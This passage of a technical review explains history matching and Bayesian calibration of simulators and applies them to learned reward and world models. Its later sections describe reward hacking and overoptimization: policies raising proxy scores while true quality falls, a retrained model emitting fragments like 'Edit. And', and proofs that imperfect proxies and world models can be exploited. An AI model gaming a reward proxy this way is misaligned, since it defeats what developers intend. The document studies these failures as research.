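and the analyst discards the setting. If the new runs had moved the prediction to 12, the implausibility would have been 1.76 and the setting would have stayed. The observation is the same in both waves. All the new information is about the simulator.

Later emulators are more accurate partly because the runs are closer together and partly because a simulator's output usually varies more smoothly over a smaller region. Vernon and colleagues demonstrate this with a chemical whose concentration grows exponentially at an unknown rate. They ran the simulator at five rates between 0.1 and 0.5, compared the resulting emulator with one measurement of the concentration, and discarded all but a short interval of rates. After two more runs inside that interval, the emulator was far more precise than the measurement, so they stopped.

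That is the usual stopping rule, because better emulation can't remove the other uncertainties. With a perfect emulator, the standard deviation in the example would still be 1.12. Any setting whose true output lay between about 6.6 and 13.4 would survive screening, however many simulations the analyst ran.

Mistakes in early waves are hard to undo. Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation*, point out that an analyst can reduce the stated uncertainties later but can't increase them without starting again, because the larger values might have kept settings that were already ruled out. They advise starting with the largest uncertainty estimates the analyst believes. An overconfident emulator can also wrongly rule out settings, so Iskauskas and colleagues checked in every wave that their emulators did not reject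 any test setting that the simulator's own output would have allowed.

### What it means for a setting to survive

A setting can have low implausibility because its output matches the observation or because the analyst knows very little about its output. With the observation still at 10 and the observation and discrepancy uncertainties unchanged, a setting with an emulator mean of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has an implausibility of 0.44. A setting with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 10 has an implausibility of only 0.20, even though its mean is further from the observation, because its output is much more uncertain.

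It is a mistake to rank the surviving settings by implausibility and treat the lowest as the best fit, because a setting can survive without fitting well. *Implausibility*, a chapter of an online tutorial, explains that poorly understood settings stay in so that the next wave can explore them. A setting may also survive because the analyst hasn't yet compared it with the observation it would miss. It is therefore accurate to call these settings "not ruled out yet", but not "plausible".

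### An HIV simulator for Uganda

Andrianakis and colleagues applied the method to Mukwano, a simulator of sexual partnerships and HIV transmission. It follows imaginary individuals through their lives, and a single run takes between ten minutes and three hours. The simulator had 22 adjustable parameters, such as the rate at which people form new partnerships. The researchers wanted its output to match 18 observations from a rural population in south-west Uganda. For example, simulated HIV prevalence among men in 1992 had to fall between 8.4% and 11.2%.

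In the first wave, the researchers trained emulators on 220 settings and checked them on another 20. Mukwano is random, so they ran it 100 times at each setting and added a variance for this randomness to the implausibility formula. The emulators for two outputs, male and female HIV prevalence in 2007, failed their checks, so the researchers left these outputs out until later waves, when they became easier to emulate. Leaving them out is legitimate because a setting that badly misses one observation can be ruled out whatever its other outputs are. Screening the first large sample of settings with the emulators took under five minutes on a computing cluster. The researchers estimated that screening it with Mukwano itself would have taken around 1,000 years.

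After nine waves, the surviving region was about $10^{-11}$ of the original volume. The researchers then ran Mukwano at 500 more settings from this region, and 65% of them fitted all 18 observations. The first-wave runs had missed the HIV prevalence targets entirely.

The tiny volume makes the parameters sound more tightly constrained than they are. In 22 dimensions, cutting every parameter's range to about a third of its width reduces the volume to $10^{-11}$ of the original. O'Gara and colleagues kept 0.82% of the volume for Covasim, but they varied only four parameters, so the average reduction per parameter was about the same. The cuts to Mukwano's parameters were also very uneven. When Andrianakis and colleagues estimated a probability distribution over the remaining settings, it was flat across the whole allowed range for nine of the 22 parameters, so the observations gave almost no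 information about those nine.

The researchers set the discrepancy variance in the first waves to a tenth of the simulator's output variance, a choice they described as illustrative. A different choice would have given a different final region. In a follow-up, *History matching of a complex epidemiological model of human immunodeficiency virus transmission*, Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues (2016) also emulated how the simulator's randomness varies between settings, and needed 43% fewer simulator runs.

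The shape of the surviving region can be as useful as its size. For one of their particle models, Iskauskas and colleagues found that the surviving settings were concentrated at both ends of a banana-shaped region. A search for a single best fit could have stopped at one end and missed the equally good settings at the other.

### When no setting survives

Screening sometimes rules out every setting of the model. This can happen with O'Hagan's simple machine, whose simulator is a straight line. Suppose the analyst measures an output of 1.18 at effort 2 and 4.33 at effort 10. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the analyst guesses a standard deviation of 0.05 for the discrepancy. The line needs no emulator, so only these two terms contribute to the combined standard deviation, which is 0.054. A prediction survives if it lies within 0.16 of the measurement.

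| Measurement | Efficiencies that survive |
|---|---|
| 1.18 at effort 2 | 0.51 to 0.67 |
| 4.33 at effort 10 | 0.42 to 0.45 |

The two ranges don't overlap, so the two comparisons together rule out every efficiency. The simulator always predicts a straight line through the origin, and no such line can match the machine within the stated uncertainties.

If screening rules out every setting, the simulator's structure may be flawed, or the analyst may have understated one of the uncertainties. Andrianakis and colleagues suggest increasing the discrepancy to see how large it must be before some setting passes. If it must be very large, the simulator is probably inadequate.

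The machine example shows why that test needs care. Raising the discrepancy's standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.09 lets efficiencies between 0.45 and 0.46 survive, but the true efficiency, 0.65, survives only once the standard deviation reaches about 0.72. A constant discrepancy describes the line's error badly because that error grows with effort. An analyst who increases the discrepancy only until some setting survives may therefore keep wrong settings and rule out the right one.

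### How Bayesian calibration differs

Bayesian calibration cannot rule out every setting. The posterior probabilities must add up to one, so some settings receive high probability even if they all fit badly. Iskauskas and colleagues describe the result as the "least bad" part of the parameter space.

With the same two measurements of the machine, a flat prior on the efficiency, and independent normal errors with the same combined standard deviation of 0.054, the posterior for the efficiency is centered on 0.439 with a standard deviation of only 0.005. The estimate looks precise even though an efficiency of 0.439 predicts an output of 0.88 at effort 2, where the measurement was 1.18. That miss is more than five times the combined standard deviation.

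An analyst who compares the fitted model with the data will notice this conflict, but Bayesian calibration requires that extra check, while history matching shows the conflict in its main result. Unlike this simple calculation, a full Kennedy-O'Hagan analysis estimates the size of the discrepancy and can attribute the mismatch to it. The warning would then be an unexpectedly large discrepancy.

Bayesian calibration gives each setting a probability, which history matching can't do. A forecaster may need to know whether one surviving setting is twice as likely as another, and history matching gives no grounds for saying so. Vernon and colleagues recommend a full Bayesian analysis when the model is well tested, its deficiencies are well understood and the probabilities are essential. Even then, they would usually screen first, so that the Bayesian calculation only has to cover a small region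 with accurate emulators. O'Gara and colleagues did this with Covasim, running four waves of screening and then an approximate Bayesian calibration.

Screening first can also help an analyst learn the discrepancy. Gardner, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *Learning model discrepancy*, compared two approaches on a simulated beam with a crack in it. One estimated the parameters and a Gaussian process discrepancy together, as Kennedy and O'Hagan do. The other used history matching to find acceptable parameters, then fitted the discrepancy. Both predicted the beam's deflection almost equally well, with normalized errors of about 0.77. But the joint approach's error in the discrepancy itself was 39.3, compared with 1.7 to 2.3 for three versions of the two-stage approach.

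This one artificial example suited the two-stage approach. Gardner and colleagues had invented the true discrepancy, and they gave the screening a variance that reflected its expected size. An engineer with a real beam would have to guess that variance.

### Screening settings is different from screening queries

History matching tests parameter settings, not whether the simulator is reliable for a particular query. Gardner and colleagues show this distinction by writing implausibility as a function of both the inputs $X$ and the parameters $\theta$. The inputs are the conditions under which someone took the measurements, and the procedure discards only values of $\theta$. A surviving setting has passed a comparison only at those inputs.

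The analyst can't apply the formula directly to a new query, because there is no observation $z$ for it. The analyst can instead run the simulator at many surviving settings and look at the range of predictions, as Andrianakis and colleagues recommend for forecasting. A wide range shows that the observations don't determine the answer, but a narrow range is weaker evidence that they do, because all the surviving settings come from the same simulator and may have the same flaw.

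Suppose the analyst of the simple machine has only the measurement at effort 2. Efficiencies from 0.51 to 0.67 survive the screening, including the true value of 0.65. At effort 10, these efficiencies give predicted outputs between 5.1 and 6.7. The machine produces 4.33, well below that range, because the model leaves out friction. The screening doesn't show that predictions are less trustworthy at effort 10 than at effort 2, so the analyst would find out only by taking a measurement there.

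## How would these tools apply to a reward model or a world model?

On paper, the Kennedy-O'Hagan equation carries over to a neural proxy almost unchanged. For a query $q$, the truth is the proxy's prediction plus a discrepancy:

$$t(q) = f(q) + \delta(q)$$

For a reward model, $\delta$ is the true reward minus the predicted reward. For a world model, it is the true next state minus the predicted one. No one appears to have published an experiment that fits the Kennedy-O'Hagan model to a learned reward or world model, or that runs history matching on one. The translation is therefore inferred from how the tools work on simulators, and some of the terms fit badly.

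### The translation, term by term

| Simulator study | Reward model | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Control inputs | A prompt and a response | A state and an action |
| Parameters | Network weights | Network weights |
| Observation | A person's choice between two responses | The next state that sensors record |
| Observation noise | Inconsistent choices | Sensor error |
| Repeat runs of a random simulator | Asking more people about the same pair | Returning to the same state and repeating the action |
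| Emulator | Not needed | Not needed |

A network is fast enough to query directly, so the emulator's variance drops out of the implausibility formula. But new information about the truth has to come from people or the environment, not from more queries to the network.

The parameters are the part of the framework that fits reward and world models least well. Network weights have no true values, unlike the efficiency of O'Hagan's simple machine. They don't have a unique best setting either, because reordering the units inside a layer changes the weights without changing any prediction. The practical choice is to freeze the trained network and define the discrepancy as whatever it gets wrong. This also removes the confounding between parameters and discrepancy, because there are no parameters left to estimate.

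Another difficulty is that a network's training data are poor evidence of its errors on new data. A simulator usually comes from scientific theory, so physical observations are fresh evidence about its errors. Training a network, however, pushes its errors on the training data toward zero, so a discrepancy term fitted to those errors would make the network look almost always right. Developers would need to fit the term to data that the network has never seen.

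### What comparisons reveal about a reward model's error

Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so they can't measure the discrepancy of a single score. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a wide spread among reward models may therefore reflect real uncertainty or just constant shifts in the scores.

The quantity to model is the error in the difference between two responses' scores, $\delta(x,y_1) - \delta(x,y_2)$. If each error has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the variance of the difference is $1 + 1 - 2(0.9) = 0.2$. Similar responses share most of their error, so a reward model can rank them fairly reliably even if both scores are far off.

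Each comparison is also weak evidence. If the true difference is 1, the estimate would still have a standard error of about 0.23 after 100 independent judgments of the same pair. The Kennedy-O'Hagan formulas would hold only approximately, because each observation is a choice rather than a number with Gaussian noise.

The formula that links choices to rewards may be wrong too. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) adjusted it because people have some constant chance of making a mistake, even when one option is far better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) questioned the more basic assumption that people compare two clips of behavior by the total reward in each. It found that real choices were predicted better by a model in which people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible decisions. A developer who assumes the wrong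 formula will mistake its errors for errors in the reward model.

### What counts as an error in a world model

World models are easier to check than reward models, because the environment supplies the next state. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) measured the gap between predicted and observed states every 0.75 seconds during robot tasks. The gaps persisted and varied during a task, and the method used them to correct later predictions. This resembles learning a discrepancy during use, but each measurement covers only the action the robot took.

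The size of a transition error is a poor guide to its importance. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves this with two constructions. In a simple version of the first, one action reaches the goal 50% of the time and another 49% of the time. A world model that puts the second figure at 51% is off by only two percentage points, but planning with it selects the wrong action. In the second construction, the world model always mispredicts a detail that has no effect on reward, so its transition error is as large as possible, yet it evaluates every plan correctly.

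For planning, the discrepancy is better defined as the true cost of a plan minus its predicted cost. If the predictions for the chosen plan and the best plan are both within $D$ of the truth, the chosen plan is at most $2D$ worse than the best one. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) gives a bound of this form. In its experiments, one-step error on held-out data was almost uncorrelated with success at control.

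Sometimes the reward discrepancy is undefined because there is no true reward to compare with the prediction. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) gives the example of a video game in which a spaceship shoots at targets and earns 20 points for a bullseye. A flawed world model predicts each pixel from a small patch around it, so it fails to account for the approaching bullet and produces a garbled explosion that the game could never show. The game's rules don't determine a reward for that image.

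Talvitie's solution was to run the game and the world model side by side with the same actions, then train the reward model to give each imagined image the reward that the game gave at that step. The garbled explosion would then earn 20 points. With a flawed world model, a reward model trained this way could produce good plans in cases where even a perfect reward function for the real game led to very bad ones.

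### Screening candidate rewards

History matching could screen a set of candidate reward functions against human judgments. The candidates don't need physical parameters. *Using history matching for prior choice* (2016) applied the method to choosing Bayesian priors, which are not physical quantities.

Suppose a developer collects 400 fresh comparisons between a long response and a short one, and people pick the long response 60% of the time. A candidate reward model predicts 70%. The sampling variance is $0.6 \times 0.4/400 = 0.0006$. The developer allows a discrepancy with a standard deviation of two percentage points, which adds 0.0004. The implausibility is then

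$$I = \frac{|0.60 - 0.70|}{\sqrt{0.0006 + 0.0004}} = 3.16$$

With the usual cutoff of 3, the developer discards the candidate. Allowing for a discrepancy of three percentage points would lower the implausibility to 2.58, and the developer would keep the candidate. Someone has to choose the size of the discrepancy, as in a simulator study.

The developer couldn't search all possible weights this way. The HIV simulator had 22 parameters. A reward model's final layer needs a weight for each feature, and Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters. A more realistic plan is to screen a few dozen trained networks, or mixtures of a few scores such as accuracy and politeness.

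### Screening individual queries

Once a proxy is deployed, the developer has to decide whether to trust its answer to a single new query. There is no observation to put into the implausibility formula, so the developer can only set a cutoff on the stated uncertainty and refuse the query, or send it elsewhere, when the uncertainty exceeds it.

Xu and colleagues built a system of this kind. Their reward model takes a prompt with two responses and predicts the difference in their rewards. Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process, so it also gives an uncertainty that tends to rise for pairs unlike the training data. The system sends pairs with uncertainty above the cutoff to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower reasoning model. The table shows accuracy on two standard tests for this system and for a control that sent the same number of pairs, chosen at random.

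| | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 87.3% | 68.0% |
| Random pairs sent to the judge | 89.1% | 77.1% |
| Most uncertain pairs sent to the judge | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| All pairs sent to the judge | 92.3% | 88.1% |

In the middle rows, 42.5% of the pairs on RewardBench and 44.1% on RM-Bench were sent to DeepSeek-R1. The uncertainty was clearly informative, because using it to choose pairs beat random selection at the same number of calls. But on the hard part of RM-Bench, where a response's style can mislead the reward model, accuracy was 65.3% with the cutoff and 78.9% when DeepSeek-R1 judged every pair, so the reward model must have been wrong about many of the pairs that weren't sent.

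For world models, *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) mentions a separate classifier that learns where the model can be trusted, but its planner relies on the model everywhere and replans as errors appear. This is reasonable if the robot can recover from a bad step.

### The closest work on discrepancy terms

Engineers already use Gaussian processes to correct models of physical systems. *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) starts with known equations for a vehicle and learns the error that terrain introduces. *Prediction-Guided Control in Data Center Networks* (2026) fits a Gaussian process to the difference between a real system and a model of it, then uses the standard deviation to limit risk. The reasoning is that the difference is usually smaller and smoother than the system's full behavior.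 That may not be true of a reward model, whose errors could jump when a few words change.

*SJEPA* (Huang, 2026) makes the nearest proposal for a world model. It predicts the next state as the sum of a short symbolic equation, a Gaussian process correction and noise, which is almost the Kennedy-O'Hagan model. Huang notes that a good fit can't determine how to divide the prediction between the equation and the correction. The paper doesn't test the Gaussian process version, but an experiment with a neural network as the correction shows the same confounding.

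The system was a pendulum with drag, but the equation, whose two coefficients should have been 1 and −1, had no drag term. When the neural correction had no limit on its size, the fitted coefficients shrank to 0.33 and −0.17, because the network modelled most of the dynamics that the equation could have explained. A penalty on large corrections acted as a prior and brought the coefficients to 0.96 and −0.79, though the second was still about 20% too small in magnitude. The two versions had similar one-step errors, both far below the error of the equation alone. As with O'Hagan's machine, accurate predictions did not mean that the parameters were right.

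### A Bayesian audit of inferred rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used Bayesian methods in *The Alignment Auditor* to infer the reward a language model had been trained on. This resembles parameter calibration, with the model's behavior as the data. They took small language models of up to about a billion parameters and trained a second version of each to produce less toxic text. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, so the researchers knew what their method should infer.

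Both versions then continued the same prompts, and the researchers treated the less toxic version's text as the preferred one in each pair. They assumed the reward was a weighted sum of features from the language model, gave the weights a normal prior, and updated that prior with the Bradley-Terry formula. They split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

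For the largest model, the posterior narrowed in every round and the inferred reward predicted the preferences better. The researchers then retrained the original model with the average inferred reward from each round. The first round's reward led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developers want. The retrained model produced fragments such as "Edit. And" instead of sentences. Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

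The retraining is good evidence that the later rewards were useful for this task. The narrowing posterior is weaker evidence, because with a normal prior and the Bradley-Terry formula, new comparisons always narrow the approximate posterior that Bou and colleagues fitted, even if they contradict the old ones. The method also has no discrepancy term, so if no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward, more data will narrow the posterior around a wrong one, as happened with the straight line fitted to O'Hagan's machine. The retraining used only the average reward, so it didn't test whether the uncertainty could have prevented the hacking.

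### A worked example: penalty or refusal

A small example shows what the uncertainty can and can't do when an optimizer chooses the queries. Let $x$ be the amount of detail in a response, from 0 to 3. The proxy's score is $2x$, which always increases with detail. The true reward is $2x + 0.8 - x^2$, which peaks at 1.8 when $x = 1$ and then falls as the response becomes tedious. The discrepancy is $0.8 - x^2$.

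The developer doesn't know this formula. They have one exact measurement of the discrepancy, 0.8 at $x = 0$, and a Gaussian process prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The prior's length scale, which sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance, is also 1. For the usual smooth covariance function, the correlation between the discrepancies at 0 and $x$ is $e^{-x^2/2}$. The one-measurement formulas then give

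$$\text{correction}(x) = 0.8\,e^{-x^2/2}, \qquad \text{deviation}(x) = \sqrt{1 - e^{-x^2}}$$

A cautious developer might subtract three deviations from the corrected score and choose the response with the highest result.

| $x$ | Proxy | Correction | Deviation | Penalized score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.54 | 1.07 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.59 |
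| 1 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 1.14 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 3.01 | −2.20 |

With the penalty, the developer still chooses $x = 3$, the worst response in the range. The correction there is almost zero, while the true discrepancy is −8.2, more than eight times the stated deviation. The deviation has returned to its prior value of 1, its maximum, so the penalty stops growing while the proxy's score continues to rise. Subtracting more than about 5.2 deviations would make the developer choose $x = 0$ instead, which is safe but worth only 0.8. If $x$ could go up to 5, even that penalty would be too small.

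Now suppose the developer refuses every query whose deviation is above 0.5 and takes the highest corrected score among the rest. The search stops at $x = 0.54$, where the true reward is 1.59, close to the best possible 1.8. A refusal rule works better here because a high score can't offset a deviation above the cutoff.

Whether the rule refuses a point also depends on the prior. With a length scale of 6 instead of 1, the deviation at $x = 3$ would be only 0.47, so the rule would accept $x = 3$ and choose it. The developer can't tell which length scale is right from the single measurement at $x = 0$.

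The variance shows where the developer's knowledge ends, but the prior sets the assumed size of the error beyond that point. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the three-deviation penalty would easily have rejected $x = 3$. *Nonparametric Bayesian Optimization for General Rewards* (Zhang, Ren and Peng, 2026) makes the same distinction in general terms. A Gaussian process describes uncertainty about values, given that its assumptions hold, but not uncertainty about whether they hold.

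### Why a linear model behaves differently

In a linear Bayesian model, the standard deviation of the discrepancy has no upper limit. Suppose the developer assumes that the discrepancy is $a + bx$, with a prior standard deviation of 1 for both $a$ and $b$. The measurement fixes $a$ at 0.8 but does not constrain $b$, so the standard deviation at $x$ is $x$. The penalized score is $2x + 0.8 - 3x$, or $0.8 - x$, so the developer chooses $x = 0$.

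This penalty grows at least as fast as the proxy only because the prior on the slope is wide enough. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5 for $b$, the penalized score becomes $0.8 + 0.5x$, and the developer chooses $x = 3$ again. The true error grows with the square of $x$, so even with the wider prior, the penalty would eventually be too small.

The reward in the audit by Bou and colleagues is linear in its features. In a linear model, the variance of the inferred reward grows with the square of the distance along any direction away from the average input, so a strong correlation between the variance and the distance from the training data is nearly guaranteed. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 and concluded that the variance reliably flags unfamiliar inputs. This correlation doesn't show that the inferred reward was less accurate on those inputs, which they could have checked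 by comparing the variance with the actual errors.

By contrast, the uncertainty of Xu and colleagues' reward model has an upper limit, like the Gaussian process's, because the model's last layer turns each pair into a set of cosines, which stay between −1 and 1. That limit suits a cutoff, but a penalty based on this uncertainty would stop growing at some point, however strange the responses became.

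## Why does optimization push queries out of the valid region?

People who use a simulator usually choose where to run it. An analyst building an emulator spreads the runs over the whole input range, and an engineer runs the designs under consideration. With a reward model or a world model, an optimizer chooses the queries. It tries many responses or plans and keeps those with the highest predicted value. A prediction can be high because the response or plan is good or because the model overrates it, and the search does not separate these cases. The optimizer therefore favors queries that the model overrates.

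### Disappointment and decline

Selecting the option with the highest estimate leads to overestimation even when a proxy has no overall bias. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose this way should expect disappointment. The online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that are all worth zero, where each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option is overestimated by an average of 0.85.

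In this example, however, nobody ends up with a worse option than before. True quality falls only when the errors are of a particular kind. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that constant errors don't affect best-of-N selection, and independent normal errors don't cause a decline either. If true rewards and errors both have mean zero and variance 1, a response with a score of 4 has an expected true reward of 2. That is half the proxy score, but responses with higher scores are still better on average.

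True reward falls when the proxy's overestimate grows faster than its score, as it did in the worked example about detailed responses.

### Overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as optimization continues. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimized language models against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

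They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which describes how far the probabilities of different responses have moved from those of the original language model. For best-of-N selection they used the formula

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which gives 1.4 for N = 10 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

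$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement and $\beta$ describes how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For example, if the gold score peaked at N = 10, the formula would predict no remaining gain at about N = 740. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

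Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance.

The curves alone don't show why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues mainly blame queries that leave the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They also acknowledge that the score could fall because the proxy's random errors don't follow the well-behaved distributions that would rule out a decline.

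### More recent results

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 responses per prompt.

The best gold score that selection could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, while growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57.1%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but the gains from adding more data clearly shrink fast.

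Their theory gives a reason. It treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average gain over the original model is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons, a developer has information about at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $n$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. Beyond $K \approx \log(pM)$, further optimization has no more information to use. By this rule, ten times as much data justifies raising $K$ by only about 2.3. The experiments selected among existing responses, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

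The same rise and fall appears in current reinforcement learning. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. The reward was a grade from a cheap language model, which judged each answer against a list of criteria. A stronger judge, which cost about twenty times as much, graded test answers every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

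The stronger judge isn't ground truth, but a constant bias in either judge couldn't make one curve fall while the other rose. Yang and colleagues also found that the answers became more alike and more formulaic. Randomly leaving out some criteria at each step reduced the decline on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4.

Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always reduce true reward. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues describe four possible patterns in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). True reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The proxy's score rises in all four, so a developer can't use it to tell which pattern applies.

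### Low average error and large regret

A natural safeguard is to test the reward model on held-out data before optimizing a policy against it. A policy is the rule an agent or language model uses to choose its actions or responses. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2025 conference paper, relates the test error to regret, which is how much worse the resulting policy is than the best one. It proves that a low enough expected test error guarantees low regret. But it also proves that for any fixed level of test error, there are realistic data distributions under which the error stays at that level and regret is large.

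Both results depend on how well the test data cover the behavior that optimization could produce. Suppose a reward model correctly scores all ordinary responses, whose true scores range from 0 to 0.9, but gives a score of 1 to one odd kind of response whose true score is 0. If this kind makes up one in every thousand test responses, the average error is only 0.001. But a policy that maximizes the model's score will always produce the odd kind, which has the lowest possible true score.

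A simple version of the reassuring result assumes that every response has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$ in the test data. An average error of $\epsilon$ then means that the error on any single response is at most $\epsilon/p_{\min}$, and regret is at most $2\epsilon/p_{\min}$. In the example, $p_{\min}$ can't exceed 0.001, so guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 this way would require an average error below 0.00005. Language models can produce so many different responses that most have a tiny probability, and the required error would be far too small to achieve or measure.

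*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that similar problems persist when developers penalize a policy for moving away from the original. The example suggests why. If the original model produces the odd response once in a thousand samples, a policy that always produces it has a KL divergence of $\log 1000$, or 6.9, from the original, only slightly more than the 5.9 for best-of-1,000 selection. Best-of-1,000 would return the odd response 63% of the time, which is the chance that it appears at least once among the candidates.

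### Reward hacking as a reversed ranking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy gives a higher score to one and the true reward gives a higher score to the other. If no such pair exists, switching to a policy with a higher proxy score can never lower the true reward.

The paper illustrates the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point per clean room, but the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is safe. For example, it prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the kitchen, which does no harm because the two are equally good under the true reward.

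The proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing has a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Suppose the set of available policies includes some policy along with every small change to its action probabilities. Then a proxy can avoid all reversals only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Given two such sums, some small change to the policy will raise one and lower the other, unless one is constant or they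 always increase together. The result still holds when only near-optimal policies are available, because that set also contains small changes in every direction.

### Exploiting a world model

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends this idea from rewards to predictions of what happens next. It assumes that the reward is correct but the world model's transition probabilities may be wrong. The paper calls a world model exploitable if it predicts a higher value for one policy than for another when the reverse is true in the real environment.

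The earlier proof doesn't carry over directly. Changing the reward leaves a policy's visits to each state unchanged, but changing the transition probabilities alters them, so the value is no longer a simple weighted sum of the visits. The new proof uses how the true and predicted values change when the policy changes slightly. Each value has a direction of steepest increase at any policy. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises the predicted value and lowers the true one, so the world model ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. If the directions agree everywhere, the world model must rank all policies correctly.

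An imperfect world model is therefore exploitable on any rich set of policies unless it still ranks all of them correctly, or every policy has the same value in the model or in the real environment. Rich sets include the set of all policies that choose actions from the current state and the set of all nearly optimal ones. The argument works for any two value functions of this kind, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues is a special case.

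The two problems differ when there are only finitely many policies. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues showed that some imperfect but unhackable proxy exists under a mild condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrected that condition and found no matching guarantee for world models.

### The safe horizon

In these theorems, a reversal counts however small the difference between the two policies' scores. To exclude small reversals, the same paper introduces a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A reversal then counts only if one policy scores higher by more than $\varepsilon$ in the true environment and the other scores higher by more than $\varepsilon$ in the world model.

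The guarantee depends on how far ahead the agent plans. If a reward loses a fraction $1-\gamma$ of its value with each step of delay, the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Later rewards still count, but less. Let $\delta$ be the world model's largest error in the probability of any set of next states, over all states and actions. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no reversal larger than the tolerance can occur if the effective horizon is at most

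$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For a tolerance of 1 and an error of 0.01, this gives

$$H = \frac{2 + \sqrt{0 + 400}}{2} = 11$$

With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$, so planning about ten times as far requires an error about a hundred times smaller.

| Largest error per step | Safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 |
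|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 0.001 | 32.6 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps |

The paper uses an environment with two actions to prove that the formula can't be improved in general. The agent earns one point per step until it falls into a state that it can never leave and where it earns nothing. The safe action never causes a fall, and the risky one does with probability 0.01. The world model swaps the two actions. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe action is worth 11 and the risky one 10, but the world model predicts the opposite. At a horizon of 100, the true values are 100 and about 50, so the same small error makes the planner lose about half the reward.

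At the safe horizon, each policy's predicted value can be wrong by up to 1, so a planner that relies on those predictions could choose a policy up to 2 points worse than the best. This loss can exceed the tolerance even though no reversal has both a predicted gap and a true gap larger than the tolerance.

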